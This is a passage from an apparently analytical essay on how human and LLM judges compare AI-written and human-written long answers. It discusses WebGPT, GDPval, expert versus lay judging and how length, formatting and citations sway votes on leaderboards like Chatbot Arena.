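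Some of that lead came from selection on the model's side. For each question, the best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers and a second model, trained to predict judges' preferences, picked one, while the demonstrator wrote only one. Judges preferred the selected answers to unselected ones from the same model 68% of the time, which is odds of 0.68/0.32 = 2.13. Against the demonstrators' answers, the selected answers won 56% of the time, which is odds of 0.56/0.44 = 1.27. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the unselected answers should therefore have odds of about 1.27/2.13 = 0.60 against the demonstrators' answers, or a win rate of about 37%. This rough estimate suggests that the model would have lost to the demonstrators without selection. Selection is still a legitimate part of the system, since a computer can quickly write 64 answers to a question and a person can't.

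One randomly chosen question gives a sense of the Reddit answers that WebGPT was compared with. It asks why we decided that certain words were "bad". The reference answer recommends a podcast about swearing and adds that curse words and swear words are different things. WebGPT's answer is that such words tend to refer to bodily functions or to insult people's religion, skin colour, ability or gender, and that we use them when emotions run high. The demonstrator's answer is long and properly sourced, and covers obscenity law and the history of two slurs. It also repeats a dictionary website's implausible claim that one racist comparison dates back "hundreds of centuries", or tens of thousands of years.

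The WebGPT team considered the 56% against human demonstrators more meaningful than the 69% against Reddit answers. The demonstrators followed much the same criteria as the judges, and both sides supplied sources that a judge could check. People go to the Reddit forum for original, simplified explanations, which the judges were not instructed to reward, and many questions there get only a few low-effort replies.

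### Writers who had the answers in front of them

*ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) controlled who wrote its references much more closely. Before they began, the 27 writers studied the instructions, attended a video session about their mistakes and took a five-question exam. The questions they answered are ambiguous. For example, "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" has two correct answers because a revolution changed the ruler that year. A good answer has to give both and explain why there are two.

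The paper's authors then judged answers to 45 questions without knowing who had written them. Each question had six answers, four from systems and two from people, which they split into three pairs. A win earned one point and a tie half a point. The reference answers took 88.9% of the points available to them, and the four systems took between 21.1% and 41.1%. (These aren't win rates of people against machines, because some pairs could match two systems or two people.)

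The reference writers worked from relevant Wikipedia passages and a list of each question's possible meanings, with the correct short answer to each. The people who wrote the second set of human answers got only the question and had to do their own research. Their answers took 74.4% of the points, still far ahead of the systems, but correctly covered only 52.7% of the possible meanings, compared with 94.3% for the references. Much of the references' completeness evidently came from the list.

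Human answers also faced weak opponents. Asked whom the "mother of dragons" had married, one system mixed up two fantasy series and described a woman who sells clay dragons at pottery fairs. A human win over that system is no more impressive than a machine's win over a podcast recommendation. The judges, whether blinded or not, had also set the criteria that the reference writers trained on.

### Professionals judging professionals

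OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) raised the standard of both the human work and the judging. People in 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, turned work from their own jobs into tasks and supplied a finished result for each. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. Many of the results are spreadsheets, slides or designs, so this is a broader test than long-form question answering. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation spent over an hour on each comparison of unlabelled human and model work.

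Claude Opus 4.1 did best in that first round, winning or tying 47.6% of the time. GDPval's headline measure counts a tie as a full success for the model, so parity is 50% plus half the tie rate. For example, if two equally good professionals tied in 20% of comparisons, each would win 40% and score 60%. Claude Opus 4.1 was therefore further below parity than 47.6% suggests.

Scores then rose quickly. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025), a walk-through of the benchmark, gives 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists 84.9% for that model in April 2026, with 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For GPT-5.5 to score 84.9% while winning only as often as it lost, about 70% of the comparisons would have to be ties, which is hard to believe. However, OpenAI has published the 220 tasks, so developers can practise on them.

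Patwardhan and colleagues measured 71% agreement between expert judges, giving half credit when one judge called a tie and the other picked a winner. Two judges picking winners at random would score 50%. WebGPT's contractors, who had far less experience but were given detailed instructions, reached 73% under nearly the same rule.

GDPval also asked further experts to rate how bad GPT-5's work was in the comparisons it had lost. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought the model had done better than the human. In about 29%, the expert found the model's work unfit for use, including about 3% where the expert called it catastrophic. In nearly half, the expert found it usable but weaker than the human's. A model can therefore lose an A/B test with work that an employer would accept. The 23% can't simply be added to GPT-5's score, because nobody re-rated its wins, and some of those would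 presumably have become losses.

Expert judging is slow, so researchers have started to reuse the professionals' work from GDPval without the expert judges. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value of AI per unit of energy, has an LLM judge compare model work with the professionals' work, with the source of each hidden and their order balanced. In a check, three LLM judges agreed with one another 72.3% to 77.2% of the time, but this doesn't establish that they agree with professionals. The GDPval team's automatic judge matched the experts 66% of the time, and did worse on work by the stronger OpenAI models, which were related to the judge.

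*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used a harder test, built from real freelance projects, and reported that 2.5% of the work by the best agent in October 2025 was judged at least as good as the professional's. By November 2026, that share had risen to 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 run at high effort, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

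### How a reference gives itself away

A blind test hides the author's name, but a judge can often guess it anyway. A Reddit answer may joke, reply to another comment or end with a note about an edit. WebGPT's answers carry numbered citations, which Reddit answers seldom do. Researchers have tried to remove several of these signs, usually at some cost:

| Sign | What the researchers did | What else it changed |
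|---|---|---|
| Citations in the model's answers | *WebGPT*'s team stripped them for the Reddit comparison and hired new judges who hadn't seen the detailed instructions | Judges lost the evidence they needed to check facts, and had to use a search engine |
| Links in Reddit answers | The same team told judges not to open them | An answer that relied on its link looked worse than it was |
| Length | Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues asked the model for 25 words, because it overran every limit, and got 52 on average against the writers' 53 | Judges saw summaries written to an artificial limit |
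| Model names in file names | Patwardhan and colleagues deleted them | Nothing in the work itself |

Of these, only the file name can be removed without changing the answer, because it is just a label. Citations are part of the answer, and a reader who wants to verify a claim is right to value them. If researchers strip them, they test a different and less useful answer. Deleting edit notes seems safer, since they rarely affect the explanation. Edit notes are also a poor clue to which answer a human wrote, because a system trained on forum posts may write them too, as Krishna and colleagues' system did.

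Style is harder to remove than any of these. Even in summaries of equal length, Instruct Davinci copied runs of about 12 words from the article, while the freelancers copied runs of about two and never a whole sentence. Patwardhan and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Claude tended to write in the first person and that Grok sometimes called itself Grok. They left these traits in because removing them would have meant rewriting the work. The WebGPT team conceded that its answers didn't read like Reddit posts even without citations.

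It is unclear how much these signs affect judges' votes, because none of these teams reports showing judges the same pairs with and without them. GDPval reports something close to this test. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, which marked them as machine-made. A longer prompt that made the model inspect its pages eliminated the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points. But the squares were also defects, and the prompt reduced other formatting errors too, so the gain probably came more from better work than from hiding that a machine had produced it.

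A cleaner approach is to have people and models produce their answers under the same conditions, so there is less to remove. WebGPT's demonstrators used the model's browser and cited sources the way it did, and the team found the two styles similar. Mazeika and colleagues didn't blind their test. Their evaluators see the professional's work marked as the reference and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in its place. This makes sense for their question, but any prejudice for or against AI work can affect the score directly.

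### Is it worth anything to beat a weak reference?

WebGPT's 69% win rate doesn't show that a model can write better explanations than people can. Some of the answers it beat were barely attempts, such as two sentences a stranger typed for upvotes. Even the demonstrators, who had 15 minutes and an unfamiliar browser, were hardly working at the limit of human ability.

Many users, though, would never have got the best human answer. Someone with an idle question about swearing can post it on Reddit and may well receive a podcast recommendation. For that person, the top-voted answer is the real alternative to a generated one, and a comparison with a professor's essay would be irrelevant. The Reddit test fits this use fairly well, since its judges had to say which answer would be more helpful to the person who asked. But a forum user can read the whole thread and ask follow-up questions, while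 the judges saw only one answer from it.

This defence applies only to weak answers that people actually receive, so it doesn't cover the XSUM references. A BBC reader sees the bold opening with the rest of the story and never has to rely on it as a summary of an article with its first sentence removed. When a model beats that text, we learn almost nothing about human ability or the service a reader would otherwise get.

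The sceptic and the defender disagree mainly about what the comparison is for. An editor who buys newsletter summaries at $4 each can learn a good deal from Instruct Davinci's tie with the freelancers. But to find out whether the model could replace her best staff writer, she needs to compare its summaries with ones by that writer or someone as good.

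## How the judge's knowledge of the subject changes the verdict

In interviews after the 2021 ELI5 test, the volunteers told Krishna and colleagues that they often didn't know the topic well enough to say whether an answer was correct, and that experts would judge the facts better. Answers that were partly correct but otherwise contradictory or repetitive were especially hard to judge.

Yet these volunteers had overwhelmingly rated the human answers as more factually correct. Some of the system's errors, such as its air-breathing boats, were easy to catch without training. But a judge who can't check the facts might also guess that the clumsier answer is less accurate, which would produce the same lopsided vote.

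### Thirteen experts in seven fields

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, gave the same kind of task to people with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject. They tested 35 candidates from Upwork on five questions each, and 13 qualified and were willing to continue. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, picking the better of two answers, saying whether the choice was difficult and writing a paragraph to explain their choice.

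The 140 questions came from ELI5 and AskHistorians, another Reddit forum. All were posted after GPT-3's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the replies. For 75 questions, the experts compared GPT-3's answer with a highly upvoted human answer. For the other 65, they compared two human answers, one with more upvotes than the other. Some fields had two or three experts, who each judged every pair, for a total of 260 judgments.

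| Field | Experts | Preferred GPT-3 to the human answer | Preferred the human answer with more upvotes | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3 | 53.3% | 76.7% | 0.52 |
| Physics | 2 | 65% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 50% | 70% | – |
| Economics | 2 | 90% | 60% | 0.40 |
| Law | 1 | 90% | 60% | – |
| Computing | 1 | 60% | 40% | – |
| History | 3 | 24.4% | 80% | 0.65 |
| Average of fields | | 61.8% | 62.4% | |

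The 61.8% figure weights every field equally, although the three historians cast 45 of the 145 votes on GPT-3's answers. GPT-3 won 78 of those 145 votes, or 54%. If we weight each of the 75 questions equally, it won about 59%. With so few questions, none of these figures is clearly different from an even split.

The differences between fields are much larger, but some are based on very little data. The 90% in law comes from ten votes by one person. The evidence for history is stronger, because three experts judged 15 questions and agreed with one another more than the experts in any other field did. But the human answers to those questions were unusually thorough, averaging 356 words against about 85 for GPT-3. The historians' verdicts may therefore reflect better human answers rather than stricter standards.

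Xu and colleagues didn't show these pairs to non-experts, so we can't tell from the table whether knowledge changed any of the votes. It does show that experts disagree. Two experts in the same field picked the same answer about 80% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that allows more than two judges, ranged from 0.40 to 0.65.

No automatic metric came close to replacing these judges. Xu and colleagues tested 12 metrics by checking how often each gave the higher score to the answer that people had preferred. On the experts' pairs, where guessing would be right half the time, ROUGE favored the preferred answer 58% of the time. The best metric, a version of GPT-3 trained on WebGPT's human preferences, reached 69%, compared with 68% for always picking the longer answer. No metric did well on all the data. On the pairs of human and machine answers from Krishna and colleagues'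 experiment, ROUGE matched the volunteers only 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

QAFactEval, which checks an answer against source documents, matched 69% of the WebGPT judges' verdicts on factual correctness but only about half of their overall preferences. Xu and colleagues also tried an early form of LLM judge on 49 pairs where all the experts in a field had agreed. It picked the experts' choice in 40 of them, including all the history pairs but only 8 of the 13 physics pairs. These were presumably the easier pairs, since the experts agreed on them.

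### The reasons that experts and crowdworkers gave

The paragraphs the experts wrote show the effect of their knowledge better than their votes do. One question asked whether the body absorbs all blood clots. The human-written answer came from someone with a clotting disorder, who said that blood thinners make clots dissolve faster. An expert marked the answer down because blood thinners can't break up clots. Most readers would have no reason to doubt a patient describing their own medicine.

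To see whether such remarks were typical, Xu and colleagues coded 50 of the experts' explanations and 50 comments by WebGPT's judges for nine qualities. The experts mentioned factual correctness 36 times and WebGPT's judges 20 times. Twelve experts and six of WebGPT's judges chose an answer for its completeness, meaning that it covered every part of the question. WebGPT's judges more often based their choice on conciseness or specific detail, both of which a person can assess without knowing the subject.

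When WebGPT's judges did discuss facts, they mostly checked whether the answer's sources supported it. One judge complained that an answer called a chemical bond the weakest kind, while its sources only described it as weaker than one other kind. This check is useful, but it can't catch errors in the sources.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The two groups judged answers to different questions, written by different models, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They also filled in different forms. The experts' form explicitly asked whether each answer contained factual errors and whether it covered the whole question, so it isn't surprising that they wrote about both. Comments by WebGPT's judges were optional and averaged 46 words, compared with 174 for the experts, which left less room to mention anything. Chance could also easily produce a difference of 12 against 6 out of 50, though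 it could not easily produce one of 36 against 20.

Experts don't always have good reasons for their preferences, either. Asked why men go bald on top but not at the sides, GPT-3 named a hormone and then suggested that the sides get less sun. The human answer offered a single theory about tension in the scalp. The expert preferred GPT-3's answer because it covered "both the hormonal and environmental causes", and then remarked that 95% of baldness is hereditary. If that is right, the sunlight explanation is doubtful at best, yet the expert counted it in the answer's favour.

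### Experts and lay people on the same answers

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, avoided the problem of different questions by showing experts and lay people the same pairs of answers. They wrote 25 requests for advice on diet and 25 on mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. Ten dietitians judged the first set and ten clinical psychologists judged the second. Each set was also judged by ten lay people recruited through Prolific and by GPT-4.

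| | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agreed with one another | 75% | 72% |
| LLM judge agreed with experts | 64% | 60% |
| LLM judge agreed with lay people | 80% | 80% |

Szymanski and colleagues don't report how often the experts agreed with the lay people, but we can work out limits from the table. The LLM judge's figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that each one compares the judge with a group's majority choice on 25 questions. If so, in diet the judge differed from the lay people on 5 questions and from the dietitians on 9, so the dietitians and the lay people must have differed on at least 4 questions and at most 14. Over both subjects, the judge agreed with the lay people on 9 more questions out of 50 than it did with the experts. When the researchers told the judge to act as an expert, it agreed with the experts on one more question in each subject and with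 the lay people on one fewer.

The experts' comments show what lay judges may have missed. One psychologist called a response "Like harmful, bad" because it told the person what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. A dietitian objected that an answer about the ketogenic diet didn't stress its dangers for someone with diabetes. Such answers can sound helpful to the person asking. The LLM judge often overlooked these problems too and tended to reward detail, so a researcher who validated it against lay people would have found 80% agreement without learning what it missed.

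In creative writing, changing the judges can reverse the result. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) had 28 readers with an MFA (the usual American graduate degree for creative writers) and 516 college-educated general readers compare human and AI passages. When the AI models worked only from instructions and examples in the prompt, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers preferred the AI's writing quality, choosing it in 50 to 62% of trials depending on the model. The trained readers also agreed with one another far more (a kappa of 0.41 against 0.08), so the general readers' result is a slight average preference among people with very different tastes.

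Lay readers and experts can disagree about a literary passage without either group being mistaken about its own preference, and such a passage has no facts to get wrong in the way that medical advice does. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), which compares several collections of literary judgments, finds that most lay readers give more weight to readability and rich vocabulary, while most experts give more weight to theme and style. Knowledge of a subject therefore changes what a judge looks for, as well as helping the judge notice errors.

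### Experts judging reports on their own research

Some experts know a topic much better than others. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, using reports that answer computer science research questions and cite the literature. Six systems, including OpenAI's Deep Research and Perplexity, wrote the reports. Five experts judged them, four in computer science and one in mathematics. Four of the five had doctorates, and the other had a master's degree.

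In the main experiment, the researchers assigned questions at random. An expert read three reports on the same question and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set of medals gives three pairwise comparisons, so 200 questions produced 600 pairs. Two experts judged each pair, and they gave the same verdict on 55.0% of the pairs.

This strict count treats a tie from one expert and a winner from the other as a disagreement. Hwang and colleagues say that half credit for such cases would raise the figure to 82.9%. That can't be right, because half credit for every disagreement would raise it only to 77.5%. Full credit for those cases would explain the 82.9%, and would mean that the experts picked opposite winners in about 17% of pairs.

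The experts disagreed partly because some systems were closely matched. They agreed 55.3% of the time when comparing the two best systems, which were nearly level, and 73.1% of the time when comparing a strong system with a weak one. They also had different personal standards. In the smaller experiments described below, where experts also scored the reports on separate qualities, one expert's preferences depended heavily on whether citations supported the claims, while another's followed coverage and relevance.

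The study was meant to check an LLM judge, which averages four scores for whether a report covers the expected points, its paragraphs are relevant, its claims have support and its citations are apt. Over the 600 pairs, the judge's verdict matched an expert's 51.6% of the time, nearly as often as another expert's did. On pairs where both experts agreed, it matched them 62.4% of the time. It was better at ranking the six systems (a rank correlation of 0.40 with the experts) than at judging single pairs (0.25). Much of the disagreement came from one system, Elicit, which the judge ranked second and the experts fifth. Hwang and colleagues suspect that they harmed Elicit's reports when converting all the reports to one format.

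Two smaller experiments then varied how well the experts knew the topic. In one, the four computer scientists each picked five existing questions in or near their own field, which gave 60 pairs. In the other, each of the five experts wrote five new questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, which gave 75 pairs. The table shows how often the LLM judge's verdict matched the expert's.

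| Verdict on | Questions in or near the expert's field | Questions the expert wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Coverage of expected points | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Support for claims | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Aptness of citations | 50.0% | 50.7% |

Hwang and colleagues attribute the drop in the first row to the kind of knowledge each task requires. A language model can draw on enough computer science to approximate a well-read researcher's opinion of a report. People who have worked on a problem for years also know which papers a good answer has to discuss and which claims their colleagues dispute, and the model can't reproduce that knowledge. The drop on support for claims fits this explanation, since specialists may expect more evidence before they accept a claim.

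The LLM judge's method probably adds to the problem, because another language model compiles its list of expected points from the systems' own reports. If every system misses a crucial paper, the list will probably omit it too, and only someone who knows the paper will notice.

The drop from 39 matches out of 60 (65%) to 43 out of 75 (57%) is uncertain, because chance could easily produce it and the two experiments used different questions. The explanation is more credible, though, because the match rate fell despite a change that should have raised it. By the second experiment, the researchers had lost access to Elicit, a constant source of disagreement, and used another system in its place.

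On relevance, the pattern reversed, and the LLM judge agreed more often with the deeper experts. To find out why, Hwang and colleagues showed the experts 151 passages from 20 reports where they and the LLM judge had disagreed about relevance, with the judge's reasoning when available. In both settings, the experts insisted on their own view only 15 to 17% of the time. They often switched to the judge's view on questions near their field, but more often called the difference a matter of opinion on questions they had written.

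This willingness to defer is a reason to be cautious about the 65.0%. Hwang and colleagues sensibly recommend near-experts for checking an LLM judge that should imitate general users. But near-experts and a language model may also agree because they overlook the same gaps, and a high agreement rate can't rule that out.

### A case where knowledge can't be the explanation

Experts and crowdworkers disagreed most about the news summaries that Narayanan reanalysed. The crowdworkers' ratings predicted one another well (at about 0.61) but did not predict the experts' ratings. Even when the four qualities were combined into one overall rating, the crowd's ratings correlated with the experts' at only 0.068.

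The three experts who rated summaries for *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) had no special knowledge of the news, so the difference between their ratings and the crowd's doesn't show that the crowd knew too little about the subject. The experts had all written about automatic summarization, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. Both groups had the article on the screen. The crowdworkers came from English-speaking countries and each had at least 10,000 approved tasks.

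Some of the faults were also obvious. One summary of a story about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped says that the incident was "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 out of 5 for fluency, and the crowd gave it 2.8. The experts gave a well-written summary of the same story 5 on all four qualities, while the crowd gave it between 3.4 and 3.8.

Fabbri and colleagues thought that each crowdworker might have formed one general impression of a summary and let it influence all four scores. In that case, the crowd's overall rating should at least resemble the experts', but the correlation between them is only 0.068. Narayanan also ruled out length as an explanation, because it had almost no relation to the crowd's scores. As Narayanan moved from a very small LLM judge to one 64 times larger, the judge's correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation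 with the crowd never exceeded 0.06.

The crowd workers' agreement is hard to explain. Narayanan estimates that about 83% of the variance in their average ratings is reliable, meaning that another five workers would reproduce it. The choice of article explains at most 16% of the variance, and the choice of system explains hardly any. The workers must therefore have agreed mostly on some quality of individual summaries that is unrelated to who wrote them, how long they were or what the experts thought.

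The same pattern would appear if someone had accidentally attached the crowd's ratings to the wrong summaries of the right article. The workers would still agree with one another, but their ratings would be unrelated to the systems, the lengths and the experts' scores. Narayanan checked that the data reproduce the published agreement figures, but such a mix-up would not change those figures. Neither paper reports such an error, so this is speculation, but it would take little work to rule out before anyone uses these ratings to argue that crowdworkers can't judge text.

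Narayanan warns against that argument for a different reason. Only the experts had a second round to reconsider their large disagreements, so the gap could come from the procedure as much as from the people.

### Should experts always judge?

The case for using expert judges is strongest when lay readers would miss a mistake that matters to the person asking. A lay reader may not know that blood thinners don't dissolve clots, and dangerous dietary advice is still dangerous even if ten people found it helpful. On questions like these, lay readers' votes measure how convincing the answers are.

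One argument against using expert judges is that many long answers are written for people who don't know the subject, and an expert is a poor substitute for those readers. Someone who already understands inflation can follow a bad explanation of it without noticing a missing step. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) similarly says that judges of fluency need only know the language and that a wide range of people is best.

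One of Xu and colleagues' physics questions asked how a loudspeaker can produce many frequencies at once. One answer compared sound to ocean waves combining into a new pattern. The first expert rejected it because ocean waves are transverse (they move up and down), while sound waves are longitudinal (they move back and forth). The second expert preferred it because the comparison was easy to picture. The first expert's objection is reasonable physics, but it hardly affects the answer's point that waves add together, which is true of both kinds. Someone curious about loudspeakers would probably have learned more from the answer with the ocean comparison.

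Experts do try to allow for readers who know less than they do. Ease of understanding decided more choices than any other quality in Xu and colleagues' sample, for both experts and WebGPT's judges, and one economics expert praised an answer for being clear to someone with no background in the subject. The psychologists in Szymanski and colleagues' experiment liked short, plain answers, and one pointed out that a long list of symptoms could alarm an anxious reader. Lay judges don't have this professional experience of how clients react. But the experts are still predicting what other people will understand, and researchers can ask those people directly.

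Lay readers can report whether an explanation made sense to them, but not whether it is true. They would rate a fluent answer highly for clarity even if it falsely claimed that jellyfish have no nerves. If they are asked simply which answer is better, they also have to judge accuracy, and they will often do so by how confident the writing sounds.

Experts don't always have to be the judges, but lay readers' preferences are only safe to rely on once somebody competent has checked the facts. If two explanations of why the sky is blue are both accurate, a curious twelve-year-old's preference between them is better evidence than a physicist's. A literature review on a narrow research topic is meant for specialists, so there is no reason to ask anyone else to judge it.

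## How length, formatting and tone sway the choice

People who can't tell whether an answer is true can still see that it is long, neatly formatted and confidently worded. These signs are often useful, since someone who knows a subject can usually say more about it, with fewer hedges, than someone who is guessing. But a language model can write a long, confident answer that is wrong.

Even judges who could check the facts may not have time. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told crowdworkers to check claims using Wikipedia or Google. Workers earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, a median of over £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for several kinds of error.

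### Confident answers and the errors people miss

Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of answers to see whether it changed which errors people noticed. Five language models wrote how-to guides, product descriptions and news summaries, mostly with a hidden instruction about style. One instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to be cautious and uncertain, as if the model didn't know the topic. The other two were to use technical language and to use short, simple words.

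Some crowdworkers marked each answer for errors, and others rated its quality from 1 to 5. The instructions might have changed how many errors the models made, so the researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table shows how many answers had a factual error according to each group, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
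| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers marked errors about three times as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones, but the researchers found errors half as often in the cautious answers. Whether the wording was simple or technical hardly affected the crowdworkers' judgments.

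The researchers' sample was small. Their percentages are consistent with errors in 6 of 48 cautious answers and 14 of 57 assertive ones, so we can't be sure that the assertive answers contained more errors. But the crowdworkers would be right only if the assertive answers contained far fewer errors.

One request was for a sloe gin recipe. With no instruction, a model called Command 52B recommended 500 grams of sloes to a litre of gin. Under the cautious instruction, it replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin instead. Under the assertive instruction, it recommended half a cup of sloes to a litre, which is well under 100 grams. Nothing in the tone of the assertive recipe would alert a reader who had never made the drink.

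The example also shows that the instructions changed more than tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors. Across all the answers, the ones people found more assertive also got higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.68), but we can't tell from this which caused which.

### What an overall rating leaves out

In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowers an overall rating. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 answers for ten kinds of error, and another group rated the same answers by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, much more than factual errors or misrepresentations of the user's text did.

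People may care about facts but not have noticed the errors. A regression also tends to underestimate the effect of anything that people mark unreliably, and the workers who marked errors agreed much less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on Gwet's AC1).

A bad first impression also affected how workers judged the facts. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed workers an answer to a different request. Workers marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in these irrelevant answers, although the mismatch didn't make them any less accurate.

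Ratings rose with answer length until repetition became a problem. ROUGE-L also tends to favour longer answers, though for a different reason.

The 900 answers included human-written references, such as WikiHow guides and professional news summaries. Hosking and colleagues report that the references were rated lower than all four models, but this is true only of ratings from people who had also filled in the error checklist. Those raters gave the references 3.50 out of 5, 0.01 points below the lowest-rated model. People who rated quality alone gave the references 3.62, ahead of two of the models.

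The checklist may have changed what people looked for. Ratings from those who used it were more closely related to almost every kind of error. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, meaning that people gave errors more weight because they had just looked for them. However, the same people marked the errors and gave these ratings. Someone who disliked an answer could have marked it down in both places, which would make the relationship look stronger even without priming. Comparing both sets of ratings with errors marked by a third group would settle this.

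### How voting sites adjust for style

Public voting sites don't control how models write, so they estimate the effect of style from the votes. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, in which each system has a hidden score θ, and add a term for style:

P(*A* beats *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B + γ*z*)).

*z* measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and γ is the effect of length, which the regression estimates together with the models' scores. It can separate length from the scores because a model's answer is sometimes the longer one and sometimes the shorter. If a model does better against the same opponents when its answer is longer, γ goes up.

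*Does style matter?* (2024), from LMSYS, which then ran Chatbot Arena, divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. A 20-token difference therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). LMSYS applied the same formula to the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases, then rescaled all the results. The coefficient was 0.249 for length and only 0.019 to 0.031 for each kind of formatting.

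Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, and its answers are typically one unit longer on the rescaled measure (presumably one standard deviation). The log odds of a 60% win rate are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. Subtracting 0.249 for length leaves 0.156, which corresponds to a win rate of 54%. By this estimate, length accounts for six of A's ten percentage points above 50%.

Adjusting for style moved some models a long way up or down the 2024 ranking:

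| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6th | 8th | 11th | 11th |
| Grok-2-mini | 6th | 15th | 15th | 18th |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16th | 14th | 8th | 10th |

Claude 3 Opus gained more from adjusting for formatting than for length, even though the formatting coefficients look tiny. This is because length and formatting overlap. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 when LMSYS left length out of the regression. Each coefficient therefore depends on which other features are included.

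In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* updated these figures for the same site and added tone and emoji. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, and the number of emoji had almost no effect. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the Maverick version "to optimize for human preference".

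Without any adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Most of that lead probably comes from other differences between the models and their answers, since the coefficients for tone are only about a tenth of the one for length. Arena, as the site is now called, takes the lead as support for the idea that people prefer emotional expression to dry facts. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to some users asking the chatbot to make fun of them, in which case a rude answer follows their instructions.

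### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations are another sign of quality that people can see without checking anything. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied 12,652 votes on chatbots that search the web. Users asked their own questions and voted between two anonymous answers with clickable citations. Answers with more citations tended to get more votes (a coefficient of 0.209), as did longer answers (0.334).

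The researchers then had a language model break the answers from about 800 conversations into claims and compare each claim with the page it cited. If users were checking the citations, those that supported the claim should have helped an answer more than irrelevant ones, but the coefficients were almost the same, at 0.29 and 0.27. An irrelevant citation might point to a page on a loosely related topic, or to one that didn't quite support the conclusion drawn from it.

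Longer answers have room for more cited claims, so both coefficients may partly reflect length. An irrelevant citation also doesn't make the claim false, and a user who already knew the claim was true would have had no reason to penalise it. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect, possibly because they were too rare for one to show.

Some users seemed to care where the information came from. Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse (−0.071), and Miroyan and colleagues suggest that its articles are often too broad, or too out of date for questions about current events. In their example, a question about sports news, the losing answer cited Wikipedia and the winning one cited a news outlet's sports section, which had newer information.

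### Where 1.3 million preferences came from

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembled 1.3 million preferences between long answers, but most of them don't come from A/B tests. The paper combined three existing collections and kept the questions that needed a detailed answer. Two of the collections, from Chatbot Arena and from Xu and colleagues, contained only about 53,000 comparisons in total before this filtering, so at least 95% of the preferences must come from the third, SHP-2, which consists of comments on Reddit and Stack Exchange.

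Preferences in SHP-2 are inferred from comment scores. A comment counts as preferred over an earlier one if it has a higher score. Requiring the preferred comment to be the later one is sensible, because early comments have more time to collect votes. But voters didn't have to compare the two comments or even read both, and they could often see how others had voted.

To find out what people preferred, Jahan and colleagues sampled 5,074 pairs, about 70% of them from SHP-2, and used software to score every answer on nine features. A simple regression on these scores picked the preferred answer 68% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o did (69%). Coherence, meaning how logically the answer was organised, had the largest weight at 0.59, followed by completeness at 0.41. Factual accuracy had a weight of only 0.05.

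The weight for accuracy seems to confirm what Hosking and colleagues found, but it is weaker evidence because the accuracy score came from a program that may have missed errors. A poor measure of accuracy would get a low weight even if voters cared only about accuracy. Relevance had a weight of −0.31, which is very unlikely to mean that people prefer irrelevant answers. Jahan and colleagues suggest that wordy answers scored well on relevance but lost the vote. Another likely cause is that a language model scored both relevance and coherence. If the two scores usually rise and fall together, a regression can give one a large positive weight and the other a negative one, and neither weight means much by itself.

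### The order of the answers

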